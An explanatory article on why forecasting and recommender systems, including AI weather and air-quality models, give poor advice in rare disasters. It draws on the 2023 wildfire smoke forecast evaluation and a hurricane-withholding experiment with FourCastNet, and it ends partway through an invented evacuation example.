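# When recommender systems fail in disasters and other rare conditions

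## Why a model that is usually right can give harmful advice in a disaster

A recommender system is software that predicts what a person will want, or what will happen to them, and uses the prediction to make a suggestion. Familiar systems suggest products on Amazon or videos on YouTube. More broadly, the term also covers forecasts and alerts that include advice, such as an air-quality forecast that tells people whether to exercise outdoors, or a hospital alert that tells staff which patient to see first. Most of these systems use recorded examples, called training data, to estimate how inputs relate to outcomes. Because disasters are rare, the training data contain few or no examples of them, so a system that has worked well for years can give bad advice in a disaster, when good advice matters most.

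Six cases are relevant to this problem: advice on going outdoors in the wildfire smoke of 2023, a weather model trained without strong hurricanes, phone earthquake alerts in Türkiye in 2023, navigation apps during the Los Angeles fires of 2017, shopping recommendations in March 2020, and sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19. A social media feed that spreads rumours in a storm because they get clicks is a different kind of failure, since the feed is still optimising its ordinary objective. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported this pattern, and the OECD's *AI Algorithms Amplify Extreme Weather Misinformation, Endangering Lives* records it as an incident.

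### From a prediction to advice

Recommender systems in online shops and video services work in two steps, according to the survey *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023). The system first predicts how much a user will like each candidate item. It then ranks the candidates, sometimes reorders them for variety or business reasons, and shows the top of the list.

Advice about a hazard usually depends on a threshold, whereas a shop's recommender ranks items. Suppose an app forecasts PM2.5 (the mass of airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, in micrograms per cubic metre of air) and tells people to stay indoors when the forecast is above 50. If the app forecasts 10 and the level turns out to be 30, its advice is still right. But if it forecasts 40 and the level reaches 300, a runner who relies on the app goes out into thick smoke. The runner sees only the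 advice, so an error matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold.

Developers mostly score a system's predictions, averaging over all the cases in a test set. Xu and colleagues list root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, among the standard measures for systems that predict ratings. Other measures average the errors without squaring them. Either way, the result is one number for all conditions together.

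### What an average hides

If a share p of all cases falls in rare conditions, then

average error = (1 − p) × error in common conditions + p × error in rare ones.

Suppose a forecast has an error of 5 on 364 days of the year and an error of 200 on the one day of a disaster. Its average error is (364 × 5 + 200) / 365, or about 5.5, and someone who knew only that figure would think the forecast excellent. A second forecast has an error of 6 on ordinary days and only 20 in the disaster, for an average of about 6.0. A developer who chose the forecast with the lower average error would choose the first, even though its error in the disaster is ten times as large.

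Squaring the errors helps here, since the disaster day would then make up about four fifths of the total. But it helps only if the test data contain a disaster, and real failures are seldom as lopsided as the invented one. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) scored weather models by root mean square error and still found that the overall ranking did not hold on extreme days. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all of 2020 the AI models mostly had smaller errors, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every forecast range.

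Three other measures make such failures easier to see. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the system flagged, and precision is the share of its warnings that were right. If one day a year is dangerous, a system that never issues a warning is right 99.7% of the time but has a recall of zero. The third measure is the persistence baseline, a forecast that the latest measured value will continue. *Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?* (2024) compares six pollution forecasts with this baseline. Persistence always misses the onset of a disaster, but once smoke has arrived, it predicts that the smoke will continue. A model that does worse than persistence during the event is less useful to people than the latest reading from the nearest monitor.

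### How a disaster differs from the training data

Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data, which can happen in two basic ways. In one, called input shift or covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the chance of each outcome Y given the input X, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of people's heights and weights, which have changed over the past century. A clothes shop that recommended sizes from century-old measurements would have many customers whose measurements were outside its records, even though a given body would still take the same size.

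The other kind is concept shift, or concept drift, in which the inputs look familiar but no longer mean what they meant in training. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of "local news", whose meaning depends on where the newspaper is. Software that learned to file stories for a paper in Leeds would misfile the same stories in Lyon, though no single story would look odd. Disasters have the same effect. A house that draws no electricity on an ordinary evening is probably empty, but during a power cut the same reading is no sign that everyone is out. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept drift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because the relation between input and outcome is what the model estimates.

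Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to distinguish in a disaster than in theory. Identifying a concept shift requires knowing how inputs and outcomes were related before, and the training data has no such record for inputs it never contained. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the old and new inputs do not overlap, and proposes a replacement that can still be measured. In an unprecedented disaster, the standard definitions may therefore give no clear answer about which shift occurred.

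The distinction between unseen events and unseen severity matters more for interpreting the evidence. An unseen event is a new event whose severity is within the range of the training data, while unseen severity means an event stronger than any in that data. For a river model trained on floods of up to four metres, a flood of three and a half metres next spring would be an unseen event, and a flood of six metres would be unseen severity. Every future flood is new, so a useful model has to handle unseen events, and there is evidence that models can. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was unprecedented there. GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because the weather pattern resembled past extremes in other regions.

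A test on unseen events may not test unseen severity. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) describes a benchmark that leaves out one incident at a time from 1,375 California wildfires. This is a demanding test of unseen events but rarely of unseen severity, because on any single measure of severity, leaving out any fire except the strongest still leaves a stronger one in the data. The weather records in Zhang and colleagues' study come closer to unseen severity, but only locally. In that study, a record is a value beyond anything from 1979 to 2017 for that place and calendar month, so a record temperature in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain.

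### Why learned models predict too little

For one common method the ceiling is a matter of arithmetic. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts a new case into a group of similar training cases and returns the average outcome of that group, and the forest averages the trees. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write the prediction for a new input X₀ as a weighted average of the training outcomes Y₁ to Yₙ:

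Ŷ(X₀) = w₁Y₁ + … + wₙYₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1.

The prediction therefore can never be higher than the largest outcome in the training data or lower than the smallest. If the worst smoke in the records measured 150, the forest cannot forecast 151, regardless of the satellite data. The paper's example is corn in Iowa, where yields have risen for decades with better seed and farming. A forest trained on past harvests cannot forecast a record yield, even when the trend points to one. For 2015, its error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of plain linear regression. *Progression* (2024) reports the same behaviour in simulations, where a classical forest predicts constants outside its training data.

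The 2019 paper addresses this problem by first fitting a linear regression and then using the forest to predict only the regression's errors, so that forecasts can exceed the old maximum. This did far better than an ordinary forest in the paper's extrapolation tests. But it assumes that the linear trend continues, which nobody has measured in a disaster.

Neural networks have no such general ceiling, but their outputs often fall back towards typical values. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this on eight datasets. The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the outputs came to one constant, roughly the best single guess without seeing the input. For a model trained on squared error, that guess is the average training outcome. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals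 in the network's later layers, so the fixed terms, which do not depend on the input, dominate the output. A pollution model that behaved this way would predict near-average pollution during unprecedented smoke. However, the experiments used images and text, and the effect had exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. Kang and colleagues do not claim to know when it will occur.

Some neural networks have an upper limit on the values they can predict. In *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained a long short-term memory network, a type that carries information forward from one time step to the next, to predict river flow from rainfall in 196 Swiss catchments. It could not predict flows above a theoretical limit, which was well below the extremes in its own training data. Adding more records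 of great floods would not by itself remove such a limit.

AI weather models show a milder version of this problem. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. Most of the error was underestimation, as if an "implicit (soft) cap" limited the forecasts. The physics model showed this tendency far less. The pattern looks like a failure to extrapolate, which is also how Zhang and colleagues interpret it.

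Part of the problem comes from the training objective, and would remain even if the model had all the information available. Training on squared error rewards the model for forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that smoke reaches a town and raises PM2.5 to 300, and a 90% chance that it passes by and leaves the air at 20. The mean is 48, which won't occur in either case and is just under the app's threshold of 50. The forecast is as good as the training objective allows, but the advice based on it ignores the 10% chance of dangerous air.

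Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of the reported weakness of AI models on extremes comes from comparing such a mean with HRES, which computes one possible course of the weather and does not shrink it towards the middle. They compared newer AI models that produce many possible futures with the European centre's physics model run in the same way, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every physics run, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction of the physics runs brought their share down to about the same level, although the AI models stayed ahead on the more complete scores. The AI models also led, by a smaller margin, when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against weather stations, but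 the lead became inconsistent when they used a different reconstruction of past weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) likewise finds that recent models of this type improve forecasts of tropical cyclones in several respects.

So the blanket claim that AI models cannot forecast record heat is out of date. The three models that did badly belong to an "older generation", as Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University notes in an article by Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and their result covers one variable in one year. The narrower point about forecasts that give a single number still holds, and many apps show their users such forecasts.

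Such underprediction matters more when a miss does more harm. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted hits, misses and false alarms for single-number forecasts of record heat in 2022. The first two columns below follow from its miss rates and false alarm ratios.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Records forecast per record observed |
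|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53% | 35% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 27% | 71% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics model, HRES, predicted about half of the records, and about two in three of its warnings were false. Aurora's warnings were much more reliable, but it missed nearly three in four records. Which model ranks higher depends on the score. HRES generally does better when only days with a record are scored. At longer ranges, the AI models do better on a score that weights a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, for errors of equal size on either side of the threshold. That weighting seems the wrong way round for advice on whether to evacuate or stay indoors, and Biegert and colleagues themselves caution against it where missing a hazard is the worse error.

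They also found that all four models carried roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration, or how well the forecast levels matched what followed. In principle, an operator could therefore keep an underpredicting model and lower the threshold for a warning. But choosing the new threshold requires a record of past extremes and the model's forecasts before them, and these data are scarce.

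### When the data come late or not at all

A disaster can also make the advice wrong by cutting off or delaying the model's inputs, even when the model itself works correctly. Suppose a fire knocks out power to the nearest air monitor, and the software fills the gap with the last reading it received. If that reading was taken before the smoke arrived, the model will wrongly forecast clean air.

Smoke forecasts offer a documented example of delay, though not of an outage. Foehn, the system in *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution* (2026), gets its information about fires from satellite estimates of their emissions on the day the forecast starts. Its 11 July forecast for 18 July gave almost no chance of PM2.5 above 25 near a group of fires, because the fires had not yet ignited. No system could have foreseen them, but Foehn also has no information about whether a fire already burning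 will grow or die down. Aurora's air-pollution version has a similar limit. According to *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026), information about a fire enters only through the state of the atmosphere at the start, and the model receives no new emissions while the forecast runs. Training either system on more fires would not let it account for one that started an hour ago, but running a newer forecast with that fire in the inputs could.

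## Advice on going outdoors during the 2023 wildfire smoke

In early June 2023, wildfires spread rapidly in southern Quebec and eastern Ontario. Winds carried the smoke first to the Great Lakes and then, from 6 to 8 June, south over New York, Philadelphia and Washington (Huff, Zhang and Kondragunta, *Smoke Exposure Hazards from Wildfires*, 2026). In Baltimore, the daily average of PM2.5 had rarely passed 35 micrograms per cubic metre since 2012, but it reached 125 on 8 June. *Long-range PM2.5 pollution and health impacts from the 2023 Canadian wildfires* (2025) estimates that the fires raised North America's annual mean exposure by about 1 microgram per cubic metre. This annual figure makes the fires look minor, but Baltimore residents needed to know which few days to stay indoors.

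*Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?* tests how well six forecasts would have guided people through the 2023 fire season. Renato Berlinghieri, David Burt and three colleagues at MIT built the test around two everyday decisions, whether to go out today and at which hour. An earlier poster by Berlinghieri, Burt and colleagues, *Can individuals use smoke forecasts for personal decision-making?* (2024), gives the example of someone who has to go out to look after a sick relative and wants to breathe as little smoke as possible.

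The team also interviewed J. Nathan Matias, a social scientist in Ithaca, New York, who has a serious respiratory condition. In *Is it safe to go outside?* (2025), he writes that when he doesn't know about the pollution in advance, his best option is to stay at home, and that he does so for weeks at a time in smoky summers. False warnings therefore harm him too, by keeping him at home unnecessarily, though less than missed warnings do.

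### How the study scored the forecasts

Four of the six forecasts simulate the weather and the movement of pollution. Two of these, HRRR-Smoke and NAQFC, come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). GEOS-CF comes from NASA, and CAMS comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The fifth forecast, HAQES, is the plain average of five forecasts from US agencies. The sixth, Microsoft's Aurora, is the only AI model. Microsoft first trained it mainly on weather data and then trained it further on air-pollution data from CAMS.

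Berlinghieri's team compared the forecasts with readings from AirNow, the US Environmental Protection Agency's public air-quality service, in 30 urban areas from 1 May to 31 October 2023. Counting each urban area on each day as one area-day, the team started with 5,520 and dropped 489 that had missing readings or forecasts, which left 5,031. The imagined user checks the forecast at 12:00 UTC, which is 8 a.m. in New York and 5 a.m. in San Francisco, and plans the next 24 hours. The persistence baseline uses the monitor reading from an hour earlier.

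A day counted as smoky in an area if PM2.5 passed 35 µg/m³ in any hour, and 219 area-days met this definition. The US limit of 35 µg/m³ applies to a 24-hour average, so applying it to a single hour is more cautious, which might suit someone with asthma.

The method may have made the forecasts look less accurate, because for most urban areas the team averaged readings from monitors within 10 km of the centre but averaged the forecasts over a radius of 50 or 60 km. Pollution can vary over short distances. Matias reports that the official air quality index (AQI), which runs from 0 to 500, can be 10 on his hill and 60 in the valley a mile or two away. Where smoke is patchy, the wider average lowers the forecast peaks. Persistence avoids this problem because it starts from the same monitor readings that the team used to decide whether the day was smoky.

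### Whether to go out

Aurora flagged 25 of the 219 smoky days, and persistence flagged 69. Persistence can flag a day only if the morning reading is already above 35. So on at least 44 of the smoky days, the morning reading was above 35 but Aurora forecast no hour above the threshold.

Aurora nevertheless looks accurate if one counts the days it got right. It gave no warning on 4,805 of the 4,812 clean days, so its accuracy was

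(25 + 4,805) / 5,031 = 96.0%.

A forecast that never warned anyone would have scored almost as well:

4,812 / 5,031 = 95.6%.

The difference is 18 days, which is Aurora's 25 correct warnings minus its 7 false ones. The 96.0% is high mostly because heavy smoke rarely reaches these cities.

GEOS-CF had the opposite problem and warned too often. It flagged 169 of the smoky days, a recall of 77%, but it also gave 1,892 false warnings, so only about one warning in twelve was right. Its accuracy was 61%, far below that of a forecast that never warned. A user who followed its advice would have stayed in on 41% of all days. Random warnings at that rate would have caught about 41% of the smoky days, so GEOS-CF did better than chance.

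Among the other forecasts, CAMS found 79 smoky days with 41 false warnings, HAQES found 71 with 59, and NAQFC found 64 with 130. HRRR-Smoke, a physics model, did about as badly as Aurora, finding 27 with 7 false warnings. CAMS and HAQES had slightly higher recall than persistence (the morning reading), but their warnings were much less reliable. Persistence had a precision of 91%, higher than any of the forecasts.

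The study concludes that, for this decision, none of the forecasts is substantially more reliable than checking the latest AirNow reading in the morning. That method, known as persistence, is a weak baseline because it missed the 150 smoky days that began with a reading below the threshold. A forecast is most valuable on those days, and GEOS-CF must have caught at least 100 of them. A version of GEOS-CF with fewer false warnings would be useful. Raising the warning threshold might achieve this, but the study tests only a threshold of 35.

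### Philadelphia, Chicago and San Francisco

The study also follows three episodes hour by hour. In Philadelphia, PM2.5 passed 300 on 7 June. CAMS, NAQFC, HAQES and Aurora failed to capture the main course of the event or its scale. HRRR-Smoke correctly predicted high levels for parts of 6 and 7 June, but it predicted that the smoke would clear earlier than it did. Someone who relied on that forecast and waited until evening to go out would have met much worse air than predicted. GEOS-CF gave a false warning on 5 June but tracked the pollution reasonably well over the next two days.

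Three weeks later, smoke from Canada reached Chicago, where PM2.5 peaked well above 100 on 27 and 28 June. All six forecasts were much too low, although each predicted raised levels at some point. CAMS got the timing of the two highest peaks right, so it could have helped someone avoid the worst hours. GEOS-CF predicted the first peak but not the second, and then predicted several spikes after the air had largely cleared on 30 June.

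Matias points out that such errors cancel out in some scores. If a forecast is 80 too low on one day and 80 too high on the next, its average signed error, called bias, is zero. But a person who relied on it would have wrongly gone out on the first day and wrongly stayed in on the second.

In San Francisco, air monitors and official alerts already provided the information needed for good advice, while the forecasts underestimated the smoke. Smoke from fires in north-western California and Oregon raised PM2.5 to nearly 100 on 19 September. (The study's text says 19 June, evidently a slip, since the episode runs from 18 to 25 September.) Levels stayed around 35 for several days, but none of the six forecasts went above 35. The morning readings showed the smoke, and officials issued air-quality alerts on 19 and 20 September.

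### Choosing the hour

The forecasts did better on the second decision. To score it, Berlinghieri's team imagines someone who needs to spend one hour outside and picks the hour with the lowest forecast. The day's excess exposure is the extra pollution that person breathes compared with the best possible choice:

excess exposure = PM2.5(ĥ) − PM2.5(h*),

where ĥ is the hour with the lowest forecast, h* is the hour when the air was actually cleanest, and both PM2.5 values are measured ones. The mean excess exposure is the average of this figure over a set of days.

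Here is an invented day with only four hours to choose from:

| | 8 a.m. | Noon | 4 p.m. | 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured PM2.5 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 30 |
| Forecast A | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Forecast B | 200 | 150 | 180 | 120 |

A user who follows Forecast A goes out at 4 p.m., when the level is 90, so the excess exposure is 90 − 30 = 60. Forecast B is much further from the measured levels, but a user who follows it goes out at 8 p.m. and has zero excess exposure. Persistence predicts the same value for every hour, so it can't rank them. The study then averages over all the tied hours, which here gives 55 − 30 = 25, so Forecast A did worse than picking an hour at random would on average.

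This measure depends only on how the hours rank, so a forecast that is always double the true value scores as well as one that is exactly right. This helps explain how GEOS-CF could be useful for timing despite giving so many false warnings.

On smoky days, mean excess exposure was 19.27 for persistence and 10.48 for CAMS, which is 46% lower. It was 10.82 for NAQFC, 10.84 for GEOS-CF and 12.25 for HRRR-Smoke. HAQES, at 17.51, and Aurora, at 18.38, were only a little better than a random hour. Over all days, the means were closer together, ranging from 3.06 for NAQFC to 4.55 for HAQES, with persistence at 4.41. So although NAQFC missed 155 of the 219 smoky days, it was still among the better guides for someone who already knew the day was smoky and had to go out.

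The size of the benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. The study calls persistence a weak baseline for this task. It also assumes that people can go out at any hour, including 3 a.m., and someone who is free only between noon and six may gain less. The study doesn't compare the forecasts with a tougher baseline, such as choosing the hour that is usually cleanest in that city. Without that comparison, a forecast can score well by capturing the ordinary daily cycle of pollution, even if it doesn't predict any smoke. The benefit also varied by region. On the 37 smoky area-days in the West, GEOS-CF cut the excess from 14.93 to 6.32, while HRRR-Smoke and HAQES did slightly worse than choosing an hour at random.

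Aurora's small advantage is also doubtful. The team told Dwortzan (2026), in a *3 Questions* interview, that the AI forecast did not beat the baseline at choosing the hour. In the preprint, it was ahead by 0.89 micrograms, which is too little to matter to anyone planning a walk.

### Why the forecasts missed the smoke

Aurora's training data may well have included air as bad as Philadelphia's, even if such air was new for Philadelphia, so a lack of comparable smoke may not explain the model's poor recall. The 2023 fires themselves were new to Aurora, like each fire held out in the benchmark of 1,375 California wildfires. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* reports that the model's fine-tuning data ended in May 2022. By one measure, the severity of the fires was also new. NASA's *Exceptional Wildfire Smoke Across Canada Inundates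 the Northeastern United States* reports that Canada's fires released roughly four times as much carbon monoxide in 2023 as in the worst of the previous 20 years. But that total is for one country, while Aurora's training data cover the whole world and include September 2020, when heavy smoke affected the north-western United States.

The physics-based forecasts also failed, which is the bigger problem for this explanation. HRRR-Smoke calculates smoke from satellite observations of fires and a weather model, and it forecast only two more of the smoky days than Aurora did.

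NAQFC's developers, Huang, Stajner and colleagues (2025), explain in *Development of the next-generation air quality prediction system* why its forecast for 28 June 2023 was too low. It predicted less than 35 around the Great Lakes, while the highest readings were above 250. The model used day-old satellite estimates of fire emissions and held them constant through the day. It covered only the contiguous United States, so smoke from Quebec could enter only through another model's forecast at the border. It also left out wildfire emissions in the eastern United States. A longer record of past fires would not have fixed these faults in the inputs and set-up.

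In Dwortzan's interview, the team makes a similar point about all five non-AI forecasts. None uses all the important observations available, and in some episodes the morning air was already visibly smoky but the forecasts did not yet reflect it.

Another possible reason, according to a researcher quoted in Penn Stater's *Smoke Signals*, is that early-warning systems suit fires in the West, whereas the June 2023 smoke came from fires in the East. The regional results give this little support, because all six forecasts predicted a smaller share of the smoky days in western cities than in eastern ones. Aurora predicted just 1 of the 37 in western cities. However, the study groups its results by where the city is, not where the fire is, and 37 days is a small sample.

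The comparison with CAMS is more informative about Aurora itself. Aurora starts from CAMS's estimate of the current atmosphere and was trained on CAMS data, yet CAMS found 79 smoky days and Aurora found 25. In its developers' evaluation, using data from June to November 2022, Aurora matched or beat CAMS on 76% of the quantities they scored. The two results are compatible because the developers scored average errors over the whole globe, while the MIT team scored forecasts against a threshold in American cities during a bad fire season. Berlinghieri told Matias that Aurora seems more accurate over the whole planet but is "not a great model for local immediate forecast purposes".

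Part of the gap probably comes from Aurora's 12-hour time step. The test used Aurora's values for 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. New York time and applied each one to the 12 hours before it. Aurora could therefore miss a burst of smoke at 2 p.m., even though a single hour above 35 was enough to make the day count as smoky. A user choosing an hour with Aurora could only choose between two halves of the day. Even a perfect model would lose points in this test with steps this long. Scoring all the forecasts only at Aurora's two times would show how much the steps lowered its score, but the study does not report this.

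Another handicap is that Aurora learned from CAMS data, which are reconstructions that combine a model with observations. The study cites evidence that CAMS's reconstruction of past air quality can differ significantly from AirNow readings, particularly in wildfire smoke. Where the reconstruction was too low, Aurora learned to reproduce the error. The team expects that fine-tuning on monitor readings would substantially improve Aurora's forecasts.

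Aurora also tends to blur smoke plumes. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* compares its forecasts with those of CAMS for fires in Galicia, Spain, that began on 14 July 2022 and burned about 25,600 hectares. In the CAMS forecast, a distinct plume of carbon monoxide drifted north over the first 48 hours. Aurora started from an atmosphere that contained the plume, but within 24 hours its forecast had become smoother, with less carbon monoxide near the fires and a less distinct plume downwind. The same happened with fires in Alaska and central Russia. This resembles the pull towards typical values that researchers have found in other neural networks. But CAMS's forecast is also a model's output, not a set of measurements. Aurora also received no new fire emissions during the forecast, so the comparison can't show how much of the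 loss was blurring and how much was smoke that never entered the model.

The rarity of heavy smoke may have contributed to Aurora's misses, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of the time step, the CAMS data and the missing fire information. As the study emphasizes, none of the six systems was designed specifically for planning a person's day by the hour.

### Newer forecasts and current advice

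*Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?* was accepted by the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society* in 2026, but its results describe forecasts from 2023. NOAA has since replaced the version of NAQFC that the study tested with AQMv7, in operation since 14 May 2024. AQMv7 takes in satellite fire data every hour and covers most of North America, so it can follow smoke all the way from Quebec.

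Huang and colleagues ran the new model, AQMv7, on the smoke of 15 June to 14 July 2023. Measured PM2.5, averaged over the eastern United States, peaked at about 68. AQMv7 closely matched the peak and its timing, while the old model's predictions were far too low. This is good evidence that better inputs can fix much of the problem. But the developers tested their own model, on only one month of smoke, and did not compare it with the morning reading or measure how well it chose an hour for going outdoors. AQMv7 also repeats the last 24 hours of fire emissions for the next 72 hours, so its forecasts can still be wrong when a fire suddenly grows or dies down.

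HAQES may have room to improve as well. Li and Tong (2024) report that a weighted version of the average raised hit rates by 55% and cut false alarms by 72%. The MIT team tested the unweighted average because, as far as it knew, no public forecast used the weights. The team also warns that weighting has limits. In San Francisco all the forecasts stayed below 35, so no weighted average of them could have exceeded 35.

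In 2026, NOAA listed AQMv7 and HRRR's smoke forecasts among its current systems and planned AQMv8 for fiscal year 2028. It also listed smoke and dust forecasts from the newer Rapid Refresh Forecast System. Turner says in *Update on NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh Forecast Models* that the newer system is planned to start on 31 August 2026 and that HRRR will keep running alongside it.

Official advice in the United States relies on the AQI. Huff and colleagues say people should limit their exposure from Code Orange upwards, an index of about 100. AirNow-Tech's *Daily and Hourly AQI* explains that the daily index for PM2.5 uses the average from midnight to midnight, while the live index uses a separate method called NowCast. Because the index averages over time, it can lag behind the air outside. Matias gets an email when the AQI anywhere in his area passes a threshold, but the email reflects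 past pollution. After the smoke has gone, the index can take many hours to show that the valley is safe again. The study's persistence baseline uses the hourly PM2.5 reading, so the study's results don't apply exactly to someone who checks the AQI.

Some services have human forecasters interpret the model's output for the public. Environment Canada publishes written three-day forecasts of its own health index, which include the effect of smoke. Weather Underground's *15 sources of wildfire smoke forecasts for North America* rates them the best Canadian smoke forecasts because experts interpret the models, but it doesn't test this claim. In the summer of 2025, Matias received an alert from New York State's environmental agency partway through a 300-mile bike ride, and he finished the distance indoors. According to NOAA's *ARL collaborates on air quality model providing hourly information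 to help forecasters*, state forecasters also receive AQMv7 and can use it to advise emergency managers on whether people should evacuate or shelter at home. The MIT team's results agree with an earlier evaluation of FireWork, Canada's smoke model, which found that officials should not use the model to issue health alerts without local expertise.

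## A weather model trained without strong hurricanes

The smoke study could not separate the effect of heavy smoke's rarity from Aurora's other disadvantages. Separating them requires two copies of one model that differ only in whether their training data contain the rare event. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, built such copies for tropical cyclones, the family of storms that includes hurricanes and typhoons. They deleted the strong storms from a weather model's training data, retrained the model from scratch and tested it on the strongest storms of later years. They define a gray swan as an event that is physically possible but rarer and stronger than anything in the training data, so the experiment directly tests the model on unseen severity.

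### FourCastNet and its five training sets

FourCastNet is a neural network from NVIDIA that forecasts global weather. It takes a snapshot of 20 atmospheric variables and predicts the same variables six hours later. That prediction becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. The network learns entirely from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics model. The network itself contains no equations of atmospheric physics.

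Sun's team used the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and measured a storm's strength by the sea-level air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. In ERA5, 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the Saffir–Simpson scale, which ranks hurricanes from 1 to 5 by wind speed, and 970 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 5. The team made five training sets:

| Version | What its training data lack |
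|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
| Rand | As many snapshots as noTC lacks, picked at random from those without strong storms |
| noWP | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The deletions removed a quarter of noTC's training data, so it might have done badly just because it had less to learn from. Rand controls for this because its training set has the same size and seasonal spread as noTC's but includes every strong storm.

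Chance could also have distorted the comparison, because a neural network starts training from random numbers, and two networks trained on identical data can give different forecasts. The team therefore trained five copies on each training set, 25 in all. Each copy took about seven days on four A100 graphics processors, so all 25 took about 700 processor-days. Adapting the published FourCastNet would have taken less computing, but it had been trained on the storms that the experiment needed to withhold.

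The test set was the 20 storms in ERA5 between 2018 and 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Thirteen were in the Western Pacific, four in the North Atlantic and three in the Indian Ocean. The team ran every copy from 51 slightly different starting states for each storm. For each training set, this gave 255 forecasts per storm and 5,100 in total.

### How far the forecasts fell short

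The difference is clearest for Hurricane Lee in September 2023. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, according to a *SIAM News* article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. In the forecasts from Full and Rand, the strengthening came about a day late, but almost all of them went below 970 hPa. All the noTC forecasts had Lee weakening at first and then regaining strength very slowly, and none went below 980 hPa in five days.

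The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When the team started noTC a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, its forecasts had some skill for the first day. The forecast storms then strengthened much more slowly, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa. When the team started noTC a day after the crossing, when the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

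Full and Rand also made the storms somewhat too weak, as AI weather models commonly do. The two models did about equally well, so losing a quarter of the data did not matter much by itself, and noTC did worse because its training data lacked the strong storms.

### Why the usual scores showed nothing

The defect did not show up in the scores that developers normally report. The paper's supplement, *Supporting Information* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), compares Full, Rand and noTC on forecasts started on the 1st and 15th of each month in 2018. It scores them on winds about 1.5 km up and on the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather. The three versions had similar root mean square errors, both globally and in the tropics alone. Their anomaly correlations, which measure how well a forecast reproduces departures from normal weather, were also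 similar.

A hurricane has little effect on such a score. Suppose a forecast of surface pressure is typically wrong by 3 hPa, but by 30 hPa within 200 km of a hurricane's centre. That circle covers about 0.025% of the Earth's surface, so the global root mean square error rises only from 3 to about 3.04 hPa, and only on days with such a storm.

More specialised tests would have missed the defect too. The three versions did equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms, so a developer who checked all hurricanes as a group, most of them weak, could easily have passed noTC. The versions also had similar track errors (the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre), even for the 20 strongest storms, whose strength noTC got wrong. Large-scale winds mostly determine where a storm goes, and those winds are not rare.

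### From a weak forecast to the wrong evacuation advice

Sun and colleagues tested forecasts but not how people would respond to them. They call the noTC forecasts false negatives because the model forecast a moderate Category 3 storm when a devastating Category 5 was coming. Here is an invented example of what that could mean for a recommender.

A coastal county has an app that tells residents whether to evacuate, based on the hurricane category forecast for landfall. For a Category 3 storm, the 30,000 people in the beach zone should leave. For a Category 4 or 5, so should another 100,000 people in the low-lying zone behind it, and moving them takes 36 hours. Two days before landfall, the forecast shows a Category 3 storm hitting the county, so the app tells people in the beach zone to leave and people in the second zone to stay. The storm arrives as a Category 5, and the sea floods the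 second zone while people are still there.

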